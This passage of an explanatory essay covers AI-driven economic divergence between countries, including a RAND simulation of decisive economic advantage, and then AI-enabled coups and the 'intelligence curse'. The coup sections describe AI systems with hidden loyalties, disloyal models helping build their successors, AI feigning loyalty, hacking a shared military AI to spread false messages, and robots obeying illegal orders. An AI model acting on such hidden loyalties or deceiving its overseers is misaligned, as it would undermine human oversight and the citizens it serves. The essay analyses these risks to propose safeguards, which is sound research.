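These numbers depend heavily on full automation, including nearly all physical work, and Latham-Proença says there is no useful estimate of how much work machines will eventually do. If machines took over only half of the work people now do, growth would peak at 7.7% and the final ratio would be about 1.8. Faster progress might also shrink the gap, because a faster fall in machine costs speeds up automation in rich countries but also shortens the delay in poor ones. If machine costs halved every 18 months,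 the ten-year delay would become five years and the ratio would be 2.2. But the model leaves out trade, capital flows and the ownership of AI, and it assumes that every country eventually gets the full boost, though a country that never gets reliable electricity might not.

There are already signs of a gap between rich and poor countries. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compared 141 countries by how much of their work frontier AI could affect, and found much higher exposure in rich countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a persistent and widening gap in adoption between richer and poorer parts of the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. But low exposure doesn't fully protect a country from disruption.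 Murugan's example is Tajikistan, where money sent home by workers in Russia is worth 37% of the economy. If AI replaced those workers, Tajik families would lose the income even if no firm in Tajikistan automated anything.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Leicht worries more about countries such as Germany and Japan, which have advanced economies but no frontier developer. American workers who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes the AI companies, but German workers can't. Leicht expects the United States to give its own firms access to the best models first, and notes that by late May 2026 a few of them had already had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

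Under Latham-Proença's assumptions, a permanent delay of two months would cost a country less than 3% of its income. The head start would matter much more only if growth were far faster than 18% or the countries were competing directly. Leicht argues that they would compete directly in areas like cyberattacks and financial trading, where even a very good AI loses to a slightly better one.

Leicht thinks countries in this position will be tempted to build their own AI and protect it from American competition. Their other industries would then have to use worse AI than their foreign competitors, and would soon need protection as well. Taiwan and South Korea once protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Leicht doubts that ageing European economies could do the same. Life in a protected country might remain comfortable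 and even improve, but the country would have less to offer those leading in AI and less influence over them.

Leicht proposes that these countries offer land, power and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. They could also concentrate on things AI companies will keep needing, such as ASML's machines, Korean memory chips or German manufacturing. This fits Davidson's view that AI would be most valuable when combined with factories around the world. But the host of a data centre could only threaten to cut off the power, while the United States could still forbid the model's owner to provide access, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Access alone would also leave the poorest countries facing much of the delay Latham-Proença describes. A Malawian firm could have the best model and still find that a robot cost more than the people it would replace.

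### Why many economists expect much less

Most economists don't expect anything close to 18% growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, the median respondent in every group expected American economic growth of about 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts usually put growth at 1.7% to 2%. Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run companies as well as highly competent chief executives and robots could do every task in an automated factory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year if it happened.

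The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), so the economists hadn't seen most of this year's progress. They might now think rapid progress is much more likely. That wouldn't necessarily change their view of its effects, since they expected moderate growth even if progress was rapid.

Some estimates are low partly because they multiply several modest fractions. If AI could help with a fifth of all work, firms used it for a quarter of that, and it cut costs there by a quarter, the economy would gain a little over 1%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a more detailed version of this method. In its modest scenario, the American economy is 1.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, a slightly bigger gain than the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated.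 With much wider use and larger cost savings, the economy in the same model is 32% larger, and growth reaches 15% a year.

Economists also expect the work AI can't do to limit the gains from the work it can. A company that can design a thousand new drugs a day still has to test them on people. Korinek and colleagues assume that a large increase in one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. At their central value for how well one substitutes for the other, if machines did half of today's work for free and everyone moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold and then stop rising. The leader's gain would be enormous but limited, and its growth would not keep accelerating. Korinek and colleagues also find that faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still needs physical work. They think this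 is probably a lower bound, since they left out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

Shortages of land, energy or minerals might limit growth even with full automation, and people may choose to spend more on things they want from other people, like care, teaching and live performance. These arguments would be much weaker if robots could do nearly all physical work and build more robots. The economists surveyed were asked to imagine robots that could do much of this, so they presumably expect regulation, slow adoption or other shortages to limit growth.

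If AI raises annual growth only from 2% to 3.5%, no country will use it to outgrow the rest of the world. An economy growing at 3.5% takes about 20 years to double, but Davidson thinks the leader's output would have to double every couple of years to outgrow everyone else's. A poor country that adopted AI ten years late would also lose much less. It would be about 14% poorer than if it had adopted AI immediately, compared with 80% poorer in Latham-Proença's central case.

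## A simulation of a leading and a following economy

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on factors such as how much countries copy from each other, how quickly they can build and how much they learn from using AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, combined these factors in a model of two competing economies and ran it 4,000 times with different settings.

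Sytsma defines a country as having a decisive economic advantage if being ahead makes its productivity and income grow faster than the follower's, so that the gap keeps widening. The follower must also have no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter, unless a large shock comes from outside. A leader only 5% richer than its rival might therefore have this advantage, while one ten times as rich doesn't if the gap is closing. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term covers only economic capacity. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader would want to dominate anyone or could turn its wealth into military power.

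### The gaps between the two economies

Each economy makes one all-purpose product, using capital, human workers, and AI that can do any job a person can. The technology gap is the difference in how much each unit of labour, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap is the difference in labour per person, counting working AI as labour. The hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and power, and the capital gap is the difference in everything else that firms invest in.

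Sytsma measures all of these in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the economies are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is then:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δy is the gap in income per person, Δκ the capital gap, Δx the technology gap and Δz the deployment gap, while α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the leader's technology makes labour twice as productive and its AI gives it twice as much labour per person, the leader is about 2.6 times as rich while the two economies still have equal capital. But higher productivity makes it worth building more factories, and once capital has caught up, the leader is four times as rich. Capital catches up at once in half of the runs, and in the other half the capital gap moves 7 to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year.

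Three more equations give the yearly change in the other gaps, with Δh for the hardware gap:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range sampled |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | the leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | how fast the technology gap grows (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
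| λz | the same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | the same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | how much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The term min(Δz, Δh) is the smaller of the two gaps, because an economy learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The term with τ is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and then it acts as a brake. A fading rate λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it.

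### How a lead can feed on itself

AI may improve AI, which the model represents with a positive λx. The technology gap then grows in proportion to its own size. If λx is 0.1, a 10% lead becomes a 21% lead after about seven years, and if λx is 0.5, the same change takes less than a year and a half.

A lead can also grow because deployment produces learning. A company whose AI works in a million offices sees more of its mistakes than one whose AI works in a thousand, and can use them to build a better system, which more offices then want. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It can work even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would fade by themselves, the lead grows when:

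βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop, which is how much use improves technology multiplied by how much improvements in technology increase use. The right side is the rate at which the technology gap fades multiplied by the rate at which the deployment gap fades. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right side is 0.04. The two learning effects are 0.9 each, so the left side is 0.81 and the gap explodes. If they were 0.1 each, the left side would be 0.01 and the gap would die out.

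A richer economy can also spend its income on more data centres, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it also protects its lead, because the follower can't afford to build as much. With fast capital, the lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). When every setting is at the middle of its range and technology fades at 0.15 a year, the left side is about 0.026 and the right side about 0.028. The lead would then shrink, but only just, and a slightly higher rate of investment would make it grow.

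This loop is the most relevant to whether power spreads along with technology. Sytsma's newsletter article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. A follower that catches up in models this way may still have far fewer data centres and use far less AI in its economy.

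### What happened in the runs

Sytsma drew each setting independently and at random, with every value in its range equally likely. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. During the head start, it pulled ahead of the follower in technology, deployment and hardware simultaneously. At the top of the range, two years would produce a sevenfold lead in each. Every run covered 20 years.

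| Head start | Converged, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start had almost no effect on whether the economies converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. Slow capital only delayed the divergence. The runs missing from the table were also diverging, but slowly. After 20 years the leader in those runs was on average about 30% richer, a gap few people would call decisive.

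A hundredfold gap, by contrast, is extreme even for growth theory. If the two economies began level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If the leader grew at 18% a year, the peak rate in Latham-Proença's central case, and the follower didn't grow at all, the leader would be only 27 times as rich after 20 years. These gaps are in income per person, so if the leader had a quarter of the follower's population, a hundredfold gap would make its whole economy 25 times as large.

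AI improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%. In 80 of the remaining 82 runs, the leader reached it by turning income into hardware, and in the other two by the development flywheel alone. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap, and the fastest took about three. The median run without one took 14.5 years.

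Sytsma attributes the rarity of the flywheel to the narrow conditions it needs. The learning condition, that βρ is larger than λxλz, would be met in about 86% of the draws without an intelligence explosion. But a hardware shortage usually stops the flywheel as the leader deploys more AI, and growth then depends on the slower loop through income.

The learning effects are generous as well. At the middle of its range, β is 0.5. If a leader's AI gave it twice the follower's labour per person, and it had the hardware to match, it would extend its technological lead by about 41% a year just from using its AI more. Sytsma acknowledges that these effects have no empirical precedent and chose wide ranges for that reason.

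### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains for building data centres. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.04. The strong version makes each change 50% larger, and the weak version makes each 50% smaller. In "ecosystem containment", the follower and its friends use technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

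| Response | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

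The results against an intelligence explosion are poor partly because the cuts are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a λx of 0.30 would still be 0.24, and the technology gap would continue to reinforce itself. The cut could make λx negative only where it started below 0.06, as it did in about one in eight of the draws with an explosion. A follower that could shut down most of the leader's research would presumably do much better. The 92.8% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

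Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early and far fewer if it began late. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling the strength of the policy raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

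It is also hard to see how a follower would carry out this policy. So far the leader in AI, the United States, has been the one restricting other countries' access to chips. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person might have little left to withhold, unless it controlled something like ASML's machines.

The test also does not fully match the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that no feasible response by the follower can restore the balance. Sytsma counts the lead in a run as decisive whenever the equations are unstable, so the count includes leads that a determined follower could have stopped.

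### How much the ranges decide

The shares in these tables depend heavily on the range for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five draws out of eight. Given the ranges for the other settings, any positive λx makes the lead self-reinforcing, so at most about three runs in eight could have converged. Roughly 21% of all runs did converge, which is more than half of those that could. The shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't offer them as forecasts.

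The hundredfold gaps depend on the same choice. About 78% of the roughly 2,500 draws with a positive λx produced one, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of a positive λx at 10% would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. At 50% the figure would be 42%, and at 90% it would be 70%. Sytsma checked that the results barely change with a fiftyfold threshold, a lower share of income for capital, or a wider range of depreciation rates. These checks are useful, but they don't change the set of runs in which an explosion is assumed.

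Sytsma calculates the upper limit of 0.50 from the pace of AI software progress. Software has recently improved at a rate equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, and automating AI research might make that three to six times faster. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by the follower. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. But the dispute is over how much of a lead survives copying. If only a twentieth did, the upper limit would be about 0.1.

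The calculation also seems to measure the wrong quantity. It gives the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away, about 70% a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a leader in the model pulls away faster the further ahead it is. The calculation matches the model only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 20 times as good, the leader in the model pulls away three times as fast as the calculation implies.

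Nothing in the equations slows the growth of the lead. With λx at 0.5 and no other forces, a 1% lead would grow to a ratio with 96 digits in 20 years. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, the gap would be very large but finite.

A positive λx assumes more than the label "intelligence explosion" suggests. If everyone copied everyone else, the technology gap might shrink even while progress accelerated enormously. The evidence that AI could speed up its own improvement therefore supports only part of the assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing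 else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

These estimates are shaky. Their uncertainty range extends below 1, and the post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that the data on the inputs and outputs of AI research are very imperfect. A shortage of computing power might also stop the acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion is possible only if AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

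Copying might also be much faster than Sytsma allows. The fastest fading rate in the range, −0.30, closes about 26% of the technology gap in a year. Gan (2026) also models a leader and a follower, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and assumes that copying closes about 10.6% of the gap in capabilities every month, or more than 70% in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because Gan treats copying separately from the follower's own research, while λx combines everything that makes the technology gap grow or fade by itself. Gan chose the figure to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, and didn't measure it either. Still, if the technology gap faded at Gan's rate, only about 37% of draws would meet the condition for the development flywheel, compared with 86% over Sytsma's range.

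Theft could close the gap more suddenly. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. A follower that stole them, and had the chips to run them and the skill to improve them, would lose most of its technological disadvantage almost at once. The leader would still have more hardware, so it could run more copies of its AI.

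### What the model leaves out

The assumption that AI can replace people in every job makes it easier for the leader to pull away, because a shortage of human workers never limits what extra AI can add. In an appendix, Sytsma works out what changes if AI and people are imperfect substitutes. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment. Sytsma concludes that this would affect the speed and size of a decisive advantage without necessarily preventing one, but reports no new simulation runs to measure the effect.

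The appendix also says that this weakening disappears once AI does most of the work, but that is true only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If the economy needs both, the benefit of more AI has a ceiling, as it does in Korinek and colleagues' model. The leader could still have better technology, but it couldn't keep widening its lead just by using more AI.

Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, without accidents, misuse or loss of control. This assumption probably favours the leader, which would use the newest systems first and so be the first to encounter their faults. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that countries and firms that cope well with recurring AI accidents could overtake those that won the initial race. A follower might also learn from the leader's accidents without suffering the damage itself. But a bad enough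 failure of control could ruin both economies, in which case the income gap between them would hardly matter.

The head starts in the simulation are never negative, so the following economy never begins ahead in anything. This rules out what may be the most realistic contest, in which the United States leads in models while China leads in putting AI to work and building the infrastructure for it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* raises this possibility, and suggests that China could gain an advantage without the best models.

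The model includes no other countries and no explicit trade between the two economies. A real follower could rent the leader's AI, buy the goods it made, or join with others to build its own. Allies could also help the leader by supplying parts it couldn't make or markets large enough to pay for more data centres. It isn't obvious which side would gain more. In Davidson's account, the leader needs a bloc with more than half of world output, so middle-sized countries could decide the outcome.

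The simulation also leaves out war. A country that saw its rival become five times as rich, and expected a hundredfold gap, would have strong reasons to do more than restrict exports. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Both economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but in the simplest version each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The possibility of new "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, can give both sides a reason to cooperate.

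Sytsma and Alvin Moon later studied when rivals might agree to hold back, in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). They find that each country must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can prove to the other that it is complying. Inspections also become a weaker deterrent as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish a country caught cheating. A country that expected to win a decisive economic advantage would have even less reason to comply, since its rival would soon be too poor to punish it.

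## Political analysis: how control of AI could become control of a state

Growth models such as Sytsma's treat each country as a single actor. Real governments consist of people, and a ruler can do only what enough of those people will carry out. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned. A third official obeyed, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later. Dictators also depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and would have much less to fear from refusal if AI could do those jobs.

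### How many supporters a ruler needs

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) uses two groups to explain how rulers stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a chance of becoming an essential supporter of the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler can't do without. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but the winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and Hussein's clan. In a democracy, the winning coalition is a large share of the voters.

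The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain this with a ruler who has a fixed budget. Suppose, for example, that the ruler has a million subjects and $100 million a year. Spending it all on clinics would provide care worth $200 to each subject, while spending it all on bribes would benefit only the winning coalition. Members of a coalition of 1,000 would get $100,000 each in bribes and would much prefer them to the clinics, but members of a coalition of 600,000 would get $167 each and would prefer the clinics. A ruler who cares only about staying in office will therefore build clinics if the coalition has more than half a million members and pay bribes if it has fewer.

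Small coalitions are also cheap to keep loyal. A challenger could promise the whole $100 million to the same 1,000 people, but might choose different supporters once in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, include this risk in a formal model. If we leave out public goods and count every dollar as equally valuable, their condition says that the ruler must pay each supporter at least:

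z = m(1 − δ) / (1 − δp)

Here m is the most a challenger could pay each supporter in the first year, p is a supporter's chance of keeping a place under the challenger, and δ is the value of a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Suppose δ is 0.9. If the challenger could later pick any 1,000 of the million subjects, p is 0.001 and z is about $10,000, so the ruler can keep the other $90 million. If p were one half, roughly its value in a democracy, the ruler would have to pay 18% of what a challenger could offer instead of 10%.

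This account leaves out a lot, including that soldiers and officials also obey or refuse because of what they believe is right. Critics have also disputed some of the statistical tests of the wider theory. But the account explains why a ruler might want to replace supporters with machines, which don't need to be bribed.

Rulers have always had reasons to shrink their coalitions, but a purge is dangerous because anyone who expects to lose their place may defect first. Saddam Hussein relied on surprise. At a meeting of Iraq's leading figures in July 1979, he read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one by one, and guards took them away. The regime later executed 22 of them. A ruler with capable AI might avoid such a confrontation by automating one department after another and calling it an efficiency measure. The ruler could come to need fewer people without changing the constitution or the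 elections.

### How a few battalions can take a country

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how such a small force can succeed, using an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, other units go along and the announcement becomes true. A tenth of the army can take over this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

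*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Any of these could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy.

The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. It estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The report makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

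### A head of state with an obedient army

American soldiers are loyal to the constitution, and Davidson thinks a president would get little help from them in a coup. Military robots would have whatever loyalties their makers and buyers gave them. A president could argue that these robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and could cite a crisis with China to demand them quickly. Davidson thinks existing law might allow this, since nobody wrote it with robot armies in mind. The advantage of an army that always obeys is obvious, so the president wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist to see it.

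Carelessness could also produce this loyalty. In one of the report's scenarios, a government trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused.

A head of state could also take power gradually, without soldiers, by weakening the courts and legislature until nobody could object. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but this process had made it authoritarian by 2020. AI officials would make the process easier. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, but a leader with unlimited cheap AI staff could use those powers against every political opponent. The leader could also replace officials who might refuse to help, such as those at an electoral commission, with AI that might comply.

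Building AI to refuse unlawful orders would stop the crudest attempts, and the report recommends it, but the law is often unclear in the situations where such refusals would matter. The president and the legislature may each say that the other is acting illegally. An AI may also know less than a soldier about what is going on, so it would be easier to lie to. Refusing to take sides could also help the plotters. Davidson thinks that if 10% of military AI were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the coup could succeed.

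Filan raised the opposite problem, that AI might obey the law too well. The United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally, and perfectly law-abiding AI would have prevented that. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and hadn't thought much about how often illegal acts have improved things. AI could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, the judges could stage the coup themselves.

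A coup in the country leading in AI could also change how that country treats others. Davidson expects that an American democracy would probably share some of the benefits, because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad and many of its politicians value trade and allies. A dictator could force those companies to charge foreigners far more or stop selling to them, providing the coordination a leading country needs to outgrow the rest of the world.

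### A company with hidden control

The head of an AI company has no army and no authority over anyone else's. Davidson doesn't know of any weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup, and suggests this is because weapons need soldiers to use them and because a country usually buys from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one company's AI designed most of the weapons, the manufacturers might not need to conspire either.

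To do this, the company's head would need AI with a hidden loyalty, which would appear to serve its users while really serving someone else. The report argues that doing this to a prominent AI system in 2025 would have been very difficult, because many employees would have had to miss it. It would become easier if AI replaced those employees. One disloyal generation of AI could then help build the next, until its successors were working in the government and the army.

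The plan could still fail in many ways. Somebody might invent a better test years later and use it on a stored copy of an old model. Armies are also unlikely to give a single AI system control of all their equipment. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems, designed with the help of contractors and checked by security staff who already worry about Chinese spies. Keeping secret control of all of them might be impossible, and the company's head might not find that out until it was too late to back out.

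Competitors could make it harder still to seize power through AI with hidden loyalties. Davidson suggests that two companies with separately trained systems could test each other's AI for such loyalties. One company's AI could run a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. These checks need at least two companies of similar ability, so they would be weaker if one company had a large lead. They would also do little to stop a president who openly ordered obedient systems from both companies.

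A company's head would also have to worry that the AI was only pretending to be loyal. Davidson doubted this would deter many plotters, because a company that already trusted its AI enough to sell it would have little reason to trust it less afterwards. Filan replied that a plotter would be taking a greater risk than an ordinary seller, because they would need to get the AI into the army faster than their competitors did. Davidson agreed that this was some reason for hope.

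In another of the report's scenarios, the company builds its own army. Its AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and its robots build a large industrial base. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the company's head has the factories make swarms of tiny drones and uses them against military and political leaders.

This scenario depends on the government waiting far too long. Before the company had the drones, its data centres and factories would be at known addresses, and the government could cut off their power or send in troops. The company would probably need to do both research and construction very fast to become dangerous before anyone reacted. But a government that depended on the company for defence might hesitate, and one whose leader was working with the company wouldn't try to stop it.

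### Exclusive access, and the danger of wider access

A group might not need loyal AI throughout the government if it alone could use the best systems. In the report's example of a military coup, most officers rely on the same AI for advice. A few senior officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into this AI and make it tell everyone at once that the army supports a coup and that resistance is pointless. Like the announcement on the radio, this works by changing what soldiers expect other soldiers to do.

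Hacking autonomous weapons could be even more useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas most other attacks would only destroy them. An attacker might be able to take over many units at once if they shared a weakness.

The same problem could arise inside an AI company. If its executives kept the strongest models for themselves on security grounds, employees and outside auditors would have only weaker AI to check the executives' actions. Keeping a dangerous model internal could therefore protect the public from criminals but make it easier for the executives to abuse it.

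Giving everyone access to AI is also dangerous. Criminals and terrorists could use it to attack hospitals or power grids, and a small group of plotters might need fewer helpers if it could shut down communications at the right moment. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the safety of both concentrated and widespread access depends on whether other people can monitor how those with access use AI, challenge their decisions and correct the results.

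*AI-enabled coups* therefore proposes different rules for different AI abilities, all meant to prevent any single group from using a dangerous ability unobserved. AI that gives political or strategic advice should usually be public, because it is mostly useful and becomes dangerous mainly when only one side has it. The people protecting critical systems should get hacking tools first, and several parties should monitor how they use them. AI that can design weapons should not be shared widely, and more than one government body should oversee its development and use.

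Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a more important danger than AI-enabled terrorism, partly because many powerful people want more power and very few people want to kill everyone. A successful coup could also last indefinitely, while society could use AI to develop defences against terrorists. This judgement is about the worst outcomes, but terrorist attacks on hospitals or power grids could still do great harm without threatening the state.

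### Governments that no longer need their taxpayers

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone planning a coup. Most governments depend on taxing what their people earn, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and at work. Governments with a lot of oil have less reason to do so, and many of them treat their citizens badly, which is part of what economists call the resource curse.

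Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI able to replace most workers would have a similar effect. Like an oil field, it would need a lot of capital and produce income with few workers, and a few companies or states would control it. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether AI makes other countries' finances more like those of oil producers.

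Some governments with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was ruled by a single autocrat throughout. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to only 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, argue that such differences arose because rulers spent more on welfare when they believed their people might overthrow them.

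Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied about 100 countries between 1972 and 1994, measuring public goods that help people organise, such as civil liberties, access to radio and the freedom to strike. In countries with the smallest winning coalitions and growing unrest, oil or aid income worth 10% of the economy predicted a fall in these goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation within five years. The pattern was weaker where unrest was falling. In countries with large coalitions, such income made no significant difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of unrest primitive, and a correlation can't prove that the income caused the fall.

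These results may be consistent. The measure excludes things like public health because clinics don't help people organise a revolt. A ruler who feared revolt and had plenty of oil money could build clinics and ban demonstrations. If AI had the same effect as oil money, people in an autocracy might live longer and more comfortably while losing what remained of their ability to change the government.

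A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided this harm. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but it applies less to studies that cover many countries.

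Institutions are less certain to protect people from the effects of AI. Norwegians kept working after the oil arrived, and paid most of their government's revenue. No study covers a democracy whose citizens were no longer needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would help for long against a government with automated surveillance and drones.

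The analogy with oil also has weaknesses in the other direction. An oil field keeps its value when a neighbour finds oil, unless the price falls a lot, but an AI model may lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. If the technology spreads quickly, AI companies may not make enough profit to fund a government. The income might go instead to the owners of chips, land and power stations, whom a government could tax, or customers might benefit through lower prices.

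A government funded by AI would still depend on whoever paid its taxes. If three companies paid most of them, the theory of winning coalitions predicts that the government would do those companies special favours. Citizens would have votes, but the companies could threaten to withhold the money. That could give the companies a great deal of political power even if their owners never considered a coup.

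### Safeguards, and how well they might work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the documents that describe how AI should behave, and companies' contracts with governments, to include rules against helping with coups. They say AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. They also want several companies to supply military AI, and no one person to command enough of it to seize power. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home. A government that wanted to put down an uprising would still need human soldiers, who could refuse.

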